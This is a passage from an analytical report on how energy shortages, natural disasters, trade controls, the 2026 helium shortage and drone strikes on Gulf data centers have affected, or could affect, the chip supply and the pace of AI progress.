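Taiwan's fabs have a more immediate weakness in their electricity supply. The island imports 97% of its energy, according to *封鎖啟示錄*, a special report by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN. Natural gas provides 50.6% of its electricity, coal 31.2%, renewables about 15.4% and nuclear 1%. In February 2026, Taiwan had enough oil stored for five months but enough gas for only 11 days.

The gas arrives by ship as a liquid at about −160°C and must be stored in insulated tanks. SETN blames the small reserve on a lack of capacity at the import terminals, where local protests have delayed expansion. Vigil Consilium's *Can the energy system absorb a prolonged interruption?* (2026) does not combine the fuels into a single number of days, which is sensible because a gas-fired power plant cannot run on a five-month reserve of oil. Its November review found no material change in Taiwan's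 position since early September. Taiwan is also reviewing whether to restart a nuclear reactor.

Taiwan's gas reserve would last 11 days if all shipments stopped and nobody used less gas. If a third of the deliveries stopped, the reserve could fill the gap for 33 days, which leaves time to buy gas elsewhere. Taiwan could also cut off less important users and burn more coal, although the coal also comes by sea. Even with no gas, it could in principle send much of the remaining electricity to its chip factories, but only by severely cutting the supply to homes and other industries.

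Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, warned in 2026 that an interruption of Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry dismissed the concern and defended the resilience of the chip supply chain (Focus Taiwan, *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*, 2026). The ministry has an obvious interest in reassuring foreign customers, but recent experience gives its position some support. In June, Taiwan's state oil company did not expect gas from Qatar before early September (Liu, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*, 2026). Supply within Taiwan was still stable at the end of July, although the government had begun its winter planning early (Chuang, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*, 2026).

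Money helped Taiwan, whose government proposed an extra budget of about $19.8 billion, nearly 70% of it for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*. But money only helps while ships can reach the island, so Gelsinger's warning is strongest for a blockade and weakest for the loss of one supplier.

### How far operators can avoid these risks

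Some people expect AI to cope with all this because companies can choose where to build, and there are signs that they are doing so. EPRI, an American power industry research institute, sees new capacity in states that have little today, such as Ohio, Indiana, Pennsylvania and Louisiana. It thinks developers of large training sites are looking for power and land. Training suits remote sites because no customer is waiting for an instant reply. But a site with plenty of power may have other problems, such as flooding. XDI puts a third of the planned sites in Louisiana at high risk from river floods if they use the weaker design, and none if they use the stronger one, so the quality of construction matters as much as the choice of state.

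A second answer is to generate power on site. About a third of planned American data centers would do so, mostly with gas, according to research reported in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the largest proposals are for campuses that would run entirely off the grid. *The IEA Weighs in* notes that developers have proposed 70 GW of on-site power but have only 5.6 GW under construction.

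A data center with its own gas turbines can keep running when the grid fails, but it stops if the gas pipeline freezes. It also needs spare turbines, because it cannot draw power from elsewhere while one is under repair. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center uses. Turbines take about five years to arrive, so installing them may not be faster than waiting for a grid connection. The IEA expects data centers to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030.

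Labs can also move their work to another region if they can find spare accelerators there. Very large training runs are harder to move. If growth continues, Epoch AI expects the largest run to need the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s within about two years, more than all of Colossus 2 can provide. A lab could spread the run over several sites, but this protects it only if its software can continue on the remaining sites when one fails. Otherwise, spreading the run makes interruptions more frequent. For example, three sites that each work 99% of the time are all working at once only 97% of the time.

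AI companies can pay more for electricity than most other users. If the price doubled, their costs would rise by less than a tenth, while those of a factory that spends a third of its budget on power would rise by a third. The energy shock of 2026 partly supports this. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) reports that high prices and interrupted supplies reduced consumption in some price-sensitive countries, while American consumption was on course to grow by almost 2%, with data centers among the main causes. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States produces most of its own gas and felt the shock less. Governments also often ration electricity in a shortage instead of selling it to the highest bidder, so a data center might have to shut down before a hospital or a housing estate.

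## Natural disasters and the pandemic as tests of the chip supply

When Taiwan rationed water in 2021, its chip factories fared better than its farmers. By late May, the reservoirs that supply the island's chipmakers had fallen to about 5% of capacity, according to MSCI's *How Climate Change Affected Thirsty Chipmakers* (2021). MSCI, which rates companies for investors, looked at 31 chip sites belonging to ten companies. Between October 2020 and June 2021, the restrictions cut the sites' water supply by 8% on average, and by 10.5% at the worst point. None of the companies reported lost production. Barrett (2021) describes TSMC trucking in water from other parts of the island.

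Farmers gave up much more. *Taiwan Drought Results in Rice Area Reduction and Crop Loss* (Lin and Syngle, 2021), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, found that 74,000 hectares of rice land lost irrigation, equal to 46% of the area planted for the same crop a year earlier. The government set aside more than NT$7 billion to compensate the farmers, about nine times what TSMC was reportedly spending on water management. Agriculture uses 72% of Taiwan's water and industry only 9%, so a moderate cut in irrigation frees a lot of water for chipmaking. Taiwan also had more than seven months' supply of rice in storage, which made cutting irrigation an easier choice than it would be in a food crisis.

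TSMC estimated that a once-in-ten-years drought could reduce its annual revenue by 0.7% to 1.1%, or about three to four days' worth, as the Taipei Times (2021) reported. The 2021 drought did not stop any fabs, but earthquakes, a freeze and a flood have stopped factories, and the affected companies reported how much production they lost.

### Earthquakes in Taiwan

The earthquake of 21 September 1999 cut off power to the Hsinchu science park, which had 28 fabs, six of them TSMC's. TSMC's power, water and air systems survived, but Semiconductor Digest reported that the company had only a quarter of its usual electricity on the third day and full power on the fifth. A week after the earthquake, TSMC had 90% of its equipment ready for production and expected to scrap 28,000 wafers (TSMC 1999).

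TSMC's Taiwanese rival UMC (1999) expected to lose 25% of its September revenue and 12.5% of October's, or about 11 days of revenue in total. It had to scrap fewer than a tenth of its unfinished wafers and was back at full production in Hsinchu by 1 October.

Traders had expected much worse. Tech Monitor reported that the spot price of DRAM, the price for immediate delivery, passed $20 two days after the earthquake and then fell to $10. One newspaper had predicted that the industry might need six months to recover. Large computer makers had long-term contracts, so the jump in spot prices hardly affected them. Small shops that assembled unbranded computers had no such contracts, and some went out of business.

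Few chipmakers had bolted their machines to the floor when a major earthquake hit Taiwan in 1999. TSMC strengthened its buildings and tools afterwards (Rogelberg, 2024, *TSMC shrugs off Taiwan's biggest earthquake in 25 years*). The next big test was a magnitude 7.2 earthquake on 3 April 2024. More than 70% of TSMC's equipment was running again within ten hours and all of it within three days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). The fabs never lost power, and the extreme-ultraviolet machines were undamaged. TSMC expected to recover most of the lost production within the quarter.

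Memory makers lost a little more. Micron expected to lose up to a mid-single-digit percentage of one quarter's DRAM supply, according to Reuters' *Micron flags hit to its DRAM supply from Taiwan earthquake* (2024). A 5% loss would equal about four and a half days of production. AnandTech's *Impact of Taiwanese Earthquake on DRAM Output to be Negligible in Q2* gives TrendForce's estimate of a loss of about 1% across all DRAM production. Suppliers briefly stopped quoting prices, but the spot market soon resumed.

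The magnitude 6.4 earthquake of 21 January 2025 was weaker than the one in April 2024 but cost TSMC more, with losses after insurance of about NT$5.3 billion compared with NT$3 billion, according to TSMC's *2024 Annual Report*. The likely reason is that it struck Chiayi, close to the Tainan fabs where TSMC makes many of its most advanced and expensive chips. SemiMedia (2025) reported that it affected up to 20,000 wafers. Even so, analysts quoted by Kuo and Li in *Southern Taiwan Earthquake Disrupts Semiconductor Production* put the minimum loss at half a day of output. TSMC (2025) lowered its revenue forecast for the quarter only to the bottom of the range it had already given, and left its forecast for the year unchanged.

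When a magnitude 7.0 earthquake hit Taiwan on 27 December 2025, the shaking was strongest in the north, and TSMC's main advanced fabs in the south kept working. TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025) reported that TSMC evacuated a few fabs in Hsinchu and expected to be near full production two days later. A memory fab in Taoyuan needed at least three to five days to recover because the earthquake had broken the quartz tubes in its furnaces. Spare capacity and inventory kept the effect on quarterly output negligible, according to TrendForce's *Dec. 27 Taiwan Quake*, but chipmakers have less spare capacity now.

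TSMC's sales grew quickly despite three earthquakes in 21 months. The company forecast second-quarter revenue of about $20 billion in 2024, $28.8 billion in 2025 and $39.6 billion in 2026 (TSMC, 2024, 2025, 2026). Higher prices account for some of that growth.

### The Texas freeze

Losing heat, water and electricity for days can be worse for a fab than an earthquake. In February 2021 a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas power grid, and Samsung, NXP and Infineon had to shut down their fabs in Austin. Samsung's fab had nearly 5% of the world's contract capacity for 12-inch wafers, according to TrendForce's *Blackouts Affecting Samsung’s Texas-Based Line S2 Fab* (2021). It made radio chips for phones, chips for cars and controllers for flash memory, mostly with processes well behind the leading edge.

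The city's electricity company had warned Samsung in advance, so Samsung could shut the fab down in an orderly way. The shutdown still affected about 71,000 wafers and cost up to 400 billion won ($360 million), according to *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown* (Kim, 2021). Production was at 90% of its normal level on 31 March, six weeks after the shutdown. TrendForce had known of no damaged wafers and had thought the fab might be fully working again after a week or so.

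NXP could not send its staff back into its two fabs for 12 days, and by 11 March it had lost about a month of production (NXP, 2021). Infineon had its building services working within a week, but did not expect most products to return to their earlier output until June. It also could not make up the lost chips later, because its fab was already running at full capacity (Infineon, 2021).

Infineon needed until June to recover, whereas UMC had recovered from the 1999 earthquake in ten days. Lost wafers probably explain part of the difference. Wafers take months to finish, so a fab that loses its unfinished ones has few chips to deliver for some time after its machines restart. UMC saved more than 90% of its wafers, but Infineon did not publish a figure, so this explanation is uncertain.

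The effect on the wider market was small. Tom's Hardware's *TrendForce Estimates NAND Flash Prices Rising up to 8 Percent Next Quarter* reported a forecast that flash memory prices would rise by 3% to 8%, partly because of the missing controllers. Samsung's share of contract chipmaking fell from 18% to 17%, according to Jeong's *Impact of US Factory Shutdown*. Data Center Dynamics noted that data centers in Texas kept running through the storm.

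### The floods in Thailand

The most serious case involved hard drives, not chips. Thailand made 40% to 45% of the world's hard drives in early 2011, and the floods that began that autumn directly affected nearly half of this capacity, according to IDC research figures in CDRinfo's *Thai Floods Expected To Hurt PCs In 2012*. The affected capacity was about a fifth of world production. Western Digital, then the largest maker, had water in all its Thai factories.

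The whole industry's shipments fell by a third, much more than the flooded share. Western Digital's *Form 8-K* (2012), a filing with the American financial regulator, contains these figures:

| | July–September 2011 | October–December 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard drives shipped, all makers | 176.3 million | 118.9 million |
| Hard drives shipped, Western Digital | 57.8 million | 28.5 million |
| Western Digital's average price | $46 | $69 |
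| Western Digital's gross profit | $541 million | $648 million |
| Western Digital's research spending | $193 million | $191 million |

Hard drive shipments fell further than the flooded share partly because the water also reached plants that supplied parts to drive factories on dry land, and because blocked roads and power cuts stopped work elsewhere. The shortage then affected firms that didn't make hard drives. TWICE reported that computer makers bought fewer processors from Intel because they lacked the drives to go with them. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory would hold up AI accelerators in the same way.

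Western Digital restarted some production after 46 days. *Crisis management*, a case study based on interviews with its recovery staff, attributes this partly to a strong cash position and help from suppliers and other partners. But the company did not resume making sliders, the parts that hold a drive's magnetic heads, until 22 January, more than three months after it stopped. It expected to reach full capacity only in the third quarter of 2012. According to Evertiq's *HDD prices not to return to pre-flood levels until 2014* (2012), the research firm IHS expected prices to stay high for more than two years, although it calculated a smaller initial rise, from $51 to $66.

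Western Digital's gross profit rose by a fifth even though it sold half as many drives, so higher prices helped pay for the recovery. Its research spending barely changed. After the flood, the company began making some parts in Malaysia but kept its main cluster in Thailand, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand's Flood*.

### What losses of this size would mean for AI

None of these disasters measurably delayed AI, but the earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the delay a similar loss would cause now. The calculation below assumes that the world's entire supply of new AI chips stops for as long as the affected producer lost output, while algorithms keep improving sixfold a year. Each lost day of production then delays AI by about a third of a day.

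| Disaster | Output lost | Equivalent AI delay |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, 1999 (UMC) | About 11 days | 4 days |
| Texas freeze, 2021 (NXP) | About a month | 10 days |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 (Micron) | Up to about 5 days | Less than 2 days |
| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025 (TSMC) | At least half a day | At least 4 hours |

The floods require a different calculation because they reduced world output rather than stopping it. Suppose that production of new AI chips fell by a third for one quarter, then recovered steadily over the next six months, roughly as Western Digital expected for its own factories. The world would lose two months' worth of chips, and AI progress would be delayed by about three weeks. If better algorithms depended entirely on new chips, the delay would be the full two months.

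These disasters were all local and fairly short, though. The 1999 earthquake stopped Taiwan's best fabs for about ten days, and no later disaster has stopped a leading-edge producer for as long. The buildings and the machines that are hardest to replace survived every time. A new fab takes years to build, so an earthquake that destroyed one could cause a far larger loss. These short interruptions also don't show how long supply would take to recover if several sites failed together, or if engineers could not reach the machines to repair them.

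### The pandemic chip shortage

The chip shortage that began in 2020 lasted much longer than any of these outages. A sudden change in who wanted chips caused it. The pandemic closed few chip factories, and TSMC wrote in its *2022 Annual Report* that COVID-19 had not materially affected its business.

When lockdowns closed car plants in early 2020, car makers cancelled their chip orders. At the same time, people working from home bought computers and other electronics, so electronics makers needed more chips. Car sales recovered later that year, but by then other customers had taken the production time. An idle fab costs almost as much as a busy one, so chipmakers try to keep their lines full and had little capacity to spare. Many car makers had to pause production, as TechSpot's *Taiwan says its TSMC-led semiconductor industry has enough water until May* reported in 2021.

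The missing parts were often simple chips made with old processes, such as those that control a car's windows or regulate its power. Some cost only about $2. A car maker would have paid ten times as much, but factories had no spare capacity, and adding more took years. In April 2021, UMC's customers were paying deposits towards an expansion in Tainan that would not be complete until the second quarter of 2023, according to Argus Media's *Taiwan looks to secure water supply amid chip growth*. Because chips were already scarce, the Texas freeze did more damage than it would have done in a normal year.

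AI training continued to grow while the chip shortage halted car plants. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from May 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so PaLM took about eight times as much as GPT-3, which is growth of about threefold a year. Two models are too few to rule out any delay from the shortage, but the shortage clearly did not stop labs from training much larger models.

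AI accelerators became scarce in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, but Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold grew about sixfold that year. In the car industry's shortage, by contrast, output fell.

AI labs were protected from the 2021 chip shortage partly because they needed relatively few chips. Google trained PaLM on 6,144 of its own accelerators, a tiny order for a large chipmaker, whereas the biggest AI sites now hold the equivalent of more than a million H100s. AI companies have much more money than in 2021, but their orders now fill the most advanced production lines, so in another shortage they would have fewer other customers to outbid.

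## Wars and trade restrictions as tests, from Ukraine to the Strait of Hormuz

An earthquake ends within a minute and repairs can start the same day, but a war or trade ban lasts until somebody ends it, and it can get worse after companies have begun to adapt. The chip industry has been through several of these disruptions since 2022. The largest, the war in the Persian Gulf, was still restricting helium supplies in November 2026.

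### Ukraine's neon

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the neon that chipmakers used in their printing lasers. Both stopped work. The price had started to climb before the invasion. In China, it rose from about 400 yuan per cubic metre in October 2021 to more than 1,600 yuan by late February.

No major chipmaker reported stopping a production line for lack of neon, and TSMC's revenue grew by about a third that year. One reason is that the industry had prepared after neon prices rose roughly sevenfold following Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. Laser makers cut the amount of gas their machines needed, while chipmakers kept larger stocks and looked for other suppliers. Neon is easy to stockpile because it takes up little room when compressed. Ingas and Cryoin together made 25,000 to 35,000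 cubic metres a month, but at 150 times atmospheric pressure, a year of their output would fill about one Olympic swimming pool.

New supply also arrived quickly. The South Korean steelmaker POSCO had begun to collect neon just before the war. By October 2022, SK hynix was getting about 40% of its neon from South Korea.

Demand for chips also happened to be weak. Sales of phones and computers fell in the second half of 2022, and memory makers cut production because they had too many chips. Nobody knows whether the stocks and new suppliers would have been enough in a boom.

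### American controls on chips for China

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most powerful AI accelerators, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of many of the machines needed to make advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips to stay within the limits. The American government banned those a year later, and Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, and in August it let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump agreed to allow sales of the stronger H200 for a 25% share. Meanwhile, Chinese officials told their own companies to buy fewer American chips.

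Chinese labs adapted by stockpiling accelerators before each ban took effect, renting computing power in other countries, buying smuggled chips and switching part of their work to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. They also learned to use their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote unusually low-level code to get around the slow links between them. Yet Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban and that money had never been an obstacle.

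China has received only about a tenth of the world's AI compute since 2022. How far this has set its labs back depends on how much they would have had without the controls, which nobody can observe. If the controls halved their compute, the formula used earlier implies that Chinese labs are about three months behind where they would otherwise be, or nine months if better methods depend entirely on compute. If the controls cut their compute by three quarters, the delays would be six and 18 months. Chinese models have stayed months rather than years behind the American leaders, which fits most of this range. This does not prove that the controls caused the gap, because American labs were ahead before October 2022 and had more money.

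This is weak evidence about the pace of AI worldwide, because an accelerator that Nvidia cannot sell in China goes to an American cloud company, which has usually been waiting for it. Chips designed for the Chinese market are the exception, since few other buyers want them. After the April 2025 decision, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20s that it could no longer sell, but its revenue that quarter was still 69% higher than a year earlier.

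Holding back Chinese labs could slow labs elsewhere too, because DeepSeek publishes many of its methods and other labs use them. But scarcity also pushed DeepSeek to find methods that richer labs had less reason to look for, so it is unclear whether the controls slow other labs down or speed them up.

### Chinese controls on metals

China used its own chokepoints, gallium and germanium. It began requiring export licences for both metals in August 2023 and exported neither that month. Shipments then resumed at a lower level. In December 2024 China banned sales of both metals to the United States, and in November 2025 it suspended the ban for a year. Prices outside China more than doubled.

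AI companies hardly noticed, because they need only small amounts of either metal and traders could send it to American buyers through other countries. The price mattered more to makers of night-vision equipment and solar cells for satellites.

The limits on rare earths did more harm, though mostly to other industries. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks Ford had to close a factory in Chicago because it ran out of magnets. Chipmakers need far fewer magnets than carmakers, but they were vulnerable to a shortage of yttrium, one of the seven rare earths, which they use to coat etching chambers. By the end of 2025 yttrium was scarce outside China and its price had risen more than tenfold.

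In October 2025 China announced much wider rules. They would have covered goods made in other countries with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and officials would have reviewed sales for advanced chipmaking case by case. China suspended these rules a month later, after Trump met Xi Jinping, so the most dangerous version of the policy never took effect. Chipmaking had coped with slow licences and high prices until then, but that does not show it could cope with a refusal to sell at any price.

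### Ras Laffan and the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. *Is the Strait of Hormuz Open?* (2026), a ship count by hormuz.now, shows 127 crossings on 22 February and four on 2 March. Production also stopped on 2 March at Ras Laffan, the Qatari gas complex that supplied about 30% of the world's helium, which chip factories need for cooling and leak detection. Lichtenberg reports that Airgas, an American gas supplier, told its customers it could no longer deliver the amounts in their contracts.

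Iranian missiles hit Ras Laffan again on 18 and 19 March. The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth told Fortune (2026) that some production within about six weeks had been the best case and now looked highly unlikely. The Qatar Financial Centre, which promotes business in the country, estimated that Qatar would lose 17% of its capacity to produce liquefied gas for up to five years.

Missile damage was a small part of the helium problem. According to Fortune, it cut Qatar's yearly helium exports by 14%. Qatar supplied about 55 million cubic metres in 2025, so a 14% cut is a little under 8 million, which is less than the 14 million by which world production exceeded use that year. The damage alone would still have left enough helium. The other 86% of Qatar's exports was missing because the undamaged plants were not running normally and few ships could leave.

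Hopes of reopening the strait failed several times. A ceasefire in April led to an American blockade of Iranian ports, and an agreement in June broke down in July after attacks on merchant ships. Karen Hui of the Asia Pacific Foundation, quoted in *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026), thought Qatar would very likely not fully restart until it was confident the strait was safe.

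Other countries then made the shortage worse. In April, Moody's had named Russia's Amur plant as a possible source of relief. Krugel reports that by August Russia was restricting helium exports to cover its own military needs, and Ukrainian attacks had damaged Russian energy sites. China also imposed a temporary export ban, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). The buffers failed together, as the theory of polycrisis predicts, because governments kept helium at home just when foreign buyers needed a second supplier.

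### How East Asian chipmakers found helium

Taiwan was highly exposed to a disruption in Qatari gas supplies when the war began. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports, the trade category that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. South Korea got more than half of its helium from Qatar, according to the Qatar Financial Centre.

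Accounts of chipmakers' helium stocks differ. Hui told Krugel that the large Asian chipmakers tend to keep little in reserve. But Samsung and SK hynix had enough to last until at least June, and in March SK hynix saw "almost no chance" that the company would be affected. In April, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, cited safety stock and suppliers in several regions, according to Business Recorder's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026). The helium shortage lasted well beyond June, so chipmakers needed new deliveries whatever the size of their stocks.

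Replacement helium came largely from the United States. Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, found from customs data that by July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The switch took about four months, far less than the three to five years that Krugel gives for repairs in Qatar. But it also left Asia's chipmakers dependent on another single country, a danger Wang pointed out at the end of July. Wyoming alone produces about a fifth of the world's helium.

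Chipmakers could make the switch because they use so little helium. Krugel puts advanced chips at 10% to 15% of world helium demand, or roughly 17 to 26 million cubic metres a year. Without Qatar, the world would produce about 129 million, at least five times what chipmakers need. Chipmakers therefore faced no physical shortage as long as suppliers served them first. University scientists were among those with lower priority. Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* describes a department that was lucky to receive a delivery just before the war.

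Chipmakers could afford to get to the front of the queue for helium. Spot prices, for immediate delivery, had doubled by 21 March, but Kornbluth told Fortune that spot sales make up only about 2% of the market. Most buyers have long-term contracts, whose prices rose later and by less. DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reports that Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July. Chipmakers spend so little on gases that they could easily absorb the increase.

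High-purity carbon dioxide, which chipmakers use as well as helium, was also in short supply. South Korea's stocks fell below normal in June, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up CO₂ buying as supplies tighten*.

### The state of supply in late 2026

In early November about 30% of the world's helium was still cut off, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Sophia Hayes, a chemist interviewed for the article, had not heard of any company closing a plant. One of the three companies supplying helium to Polar Semiconductor, a small chipmaker in Minnesota, was restricting deliveries. Another scientist, Moses Chan, suggested that neon could replace helium for cooling but might cost 10,000 times as much.

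The strait was partly open. On 22 October hormuz.now reported an average of 3.1 crossings a day over the previous week, about 4% of the number before the war, while oil flows were at an estimated 82% of their prewar level. The count of crossings would miss ships that cross with their tracking transmitters switched off, which probably explains much of the gap. Neither number is an ideal measure of chipmakers' helium supply, because helium leaves Qatar in special containers, and only if the gas plants are running.

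Governments and companies have started to build helium reserves and new plants. The United States designated helium a critical material on 23 October, two years after selling its own reserve, according to Global News' *Helium designated a critical material in the U.S. amid global supply risk* (2026). China is setting up a reserve. In December Oman announced a plant that would produce 1,000 tonnes a year, according to MEED's *Oman LNG announces helium project* (2026). That is about 6 million cubic metres, or 3% of world supply in 2025, and the site at Sur lies outside the strait. The damaged units at Ras Laffan should restart by mid-2029, earlier than planned, according to Cabral's *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule* (2026).

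### The warnings and the sceptics

Several organisations expected the war to hurt chipmaking. Moody's warned in April that the supply of helium threatened the AI industry, which planned to spend roughly $650 billion on American infrastructure in 2026. It also noted that stored helium, long contracts and recycling gave chipmakers time, as Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* reported. ORF Middle East, a think tank, expected that a long helium shortage would force suppliers to break their contracts and would worsen an existing shortage of memory chips. The Qatar Financial Centre said chip manufacturing worldwide could face "meaningful constraints" if the disruption lasted through the end of the summer.

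The best-known sceptic, Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights, predicted at the end of March that losing Qatar's helium would most likely make no difference to chip sales that year (*The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, Hutcheson, 2026). He looked at nine earlier disasters, one of which had knocked out half of the world's capacity for a packaging material. In the twelve months after these disasters, chip sales, the number of chips sold and their price were on average slightly above their long-run trends. Hutcheson credits the industry's supply managers, whom he considers the best in the world.

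Hutcheson's method is enough to rule out a collapse in sales, which was his main point, but it could miss a modest, lasting loss. He compares each month's sales with a five-year centred moving average, which covers the 30 months on either side, so a disaster that permanently lowered sales would lower the average too. If sales dropped by 10% and never recovered, they would appear only about 5% below trend in the first month and 3% below it a year later. Ordinary booms and slumps in the chip market are much larger than that, and nine cases are too few to average them out. Hutcheson accepts that the monthly variation may be noise.

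So far the outcome has favoured him. The disruption met the Qatar Financial Centre's condition by lasting through the summer and beyond, and TSMC kept growing. Its revenue was $40.2 billion in the second quarter, up 33.7% from a year earlier, and $46.7 billion in the third, up 41.2%. The company expected $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion in the fourth, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

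Moody's was right about the exposure and the buffers, but it didn't estimate how long the buffers would last, and they had not run out after nine months. Hutcheson gave better guidance on sensitivity, though the buyers' wealth and low demand for helium explain the result at least as well as skilled supply management does.

In TSMC's July earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), neither Huang nor the chief executive, C.C. Wei, mentioned helium in his prepared remarks. The company expected its revenue to grow by slightly more than 40% in 2026, up from its January forecast of close to 30%. It raised its planned investment for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion and foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion. Wei did say that packaging was so tight that it limited customers' growth.

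### Whether memory makers fared worse

Memory makers looked more vulnerable than TSMC. The two largest, Samsung and SK hynix, are based in South Korea, which gets more than 70% of its crude oil from the Middle East, according to ORF Middle East. On 4 March the South Korean stock market fell by more than 12%, the worst drop in its history.

Financially, they did extremely well. Wei told analysts in July that he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct production costs), which was 86% compared with TSMC's 68%.

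World DRAM revenue rose nearly fivefold in the year to the third quarter, but shipments rose by only about 4%, so the average price per bit rose roughly four and a half times. Either a gas shortage or a boom in demand with no spare factories could have caused this, but the timing suggests the boom did. According to ORF Middle East, prices were already rising and inventories falling before the war because memory makers were moving production to high-bandwidth memory, which is harder to make and yields fewer good chips. Two BlackRock fund managers quoted by Axios also blame demand and think talk of a supply problem is misplaced.

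Still, memory output grew so slowly that a loss of a few percent would not show in the figures. The evidence against such a loss is mostly an absence of reported problems, since SK hynix offered reassurance in March and no plant closures were known by November. The case that memory makers avoided a loss is therefore weaker than the case for TSMC.

### Whether the boom hides a loss

TSMC's 41% growth does not show that the war did no harm, because we cannot observe how much the company would have grown without it. If it would have grown by 50%, for example, the war reduced its growth.

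The problem is easier than usual in TSMC's case, however, because in 2026 the company could sell every advanced chip it made. Extra orders could not raise output beyond what its factories could produce, so a shortage of gas would have shown up as idle machines. TSMC reported that its factories ran slightly fuller in the second quarter, the first full one after Ras Laffan stopped, than in the first. For the third quarter, when stocks from before the war might have been running out, it had forecast revenue of $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion. An unexpected shortage of materials would have lowered revenue, but *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reports that it came in above the top of that range.

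Revenue is an imperfect measure because it rises with prices and the move to more expensive chips. But Wei said in July that TSMC does not suddenly raise prices the way memory makers have. Because packaging was the main bottleneck, losing a few wafers would not necessarily have reduced the supply of finished accelerators.

The war may even have freed some capacity for AI by weakening demand for phones, since TSMC can shift some production between types of chip. Wei said that rising component prices and economic uncertainty were hurting demand for consumer products. In the second quarter, TSMC's revenue from phone chips fell by 4%, while revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, rose by 20%. It is impossible to say how much of the weakness in phones came from the war, because expensive memory would have hurt phone makers anyway.

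A hidden loss would also have to be large to matter much. If the shortage had cut the supply of new AI chips by a tenth from March to the end of November, the world would have lost nine tenths of a month's supply. By the formula used earlier, AI would be about nine days behind, or just under a month if algorithms depend entirely on new chips. A loss of that size is hard to reconcile with TSMC's results.

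The war could also have a slower effect, because companies that build helium plants, hold larger stocks and pay more for energy have less to spend on other things. But TSMC increased its investment during the war, so this must have affected the supply of AI chips much less than demand did.

### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centers

The war also included the first military attack on large commercial data centers. On 1 March 2026, drones struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power outages, and water damage from firefighting. It warned that repairs would take a long time and advised customers to move their work to other regions.

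Cloud companies divide each region into zones, groups of data centers far enough apart that a fire or power failure should affect only one zone. Amazon had three zones in the Emirates, and the strikes disabled two at once. The design assumes that zones fail independently, which is reasonable for accidents such as a broken electrical transformer but not for deliberate attacks. Customers who had kept copies of their data in a second country could keep operating from there, while those who relied on another zone in the Emirates might have had no working backup.

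The outage disrupted banks and shops in the Gulf far more than it disrupted AI research. The United States and China have received more than four fifths of the world's AI compute, and the Gulf shares the rest with Europe, Japan, India and all other countries. Even if the Gulf had held 2% of the world's AI compute and permanently lost all of it, the loss would have delayed AI progress by less than three days.

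Disruption in the Gulf could matter more for future projects, because the region has plenty of cheap energy and money. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts. With Colossus 2's efficiency and the same allowance for cooling, it would hold the equivalent of about 4 million H100s, or a fifth of the world's present stock. But nobody could fill it quickly. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, 4 million would be about 3% of it in two years, and losing the campus then would delay progress by about four days. Most of the chips would go elsewhere if other places had enough power.

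The strikes add a cost that investors in the region could once ignore. Investors can harden buildings, pay for air defence and spread their sites over several countries, but these measures offset some of the savings from the Gulf's cheap energy. Drones are not their only worry. In early December, MEED reported that a tax threat from President Trump was making the outlook for data centers in the Gulf less certain.

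## Money, public consent and skilled workers: market data, polls and project records

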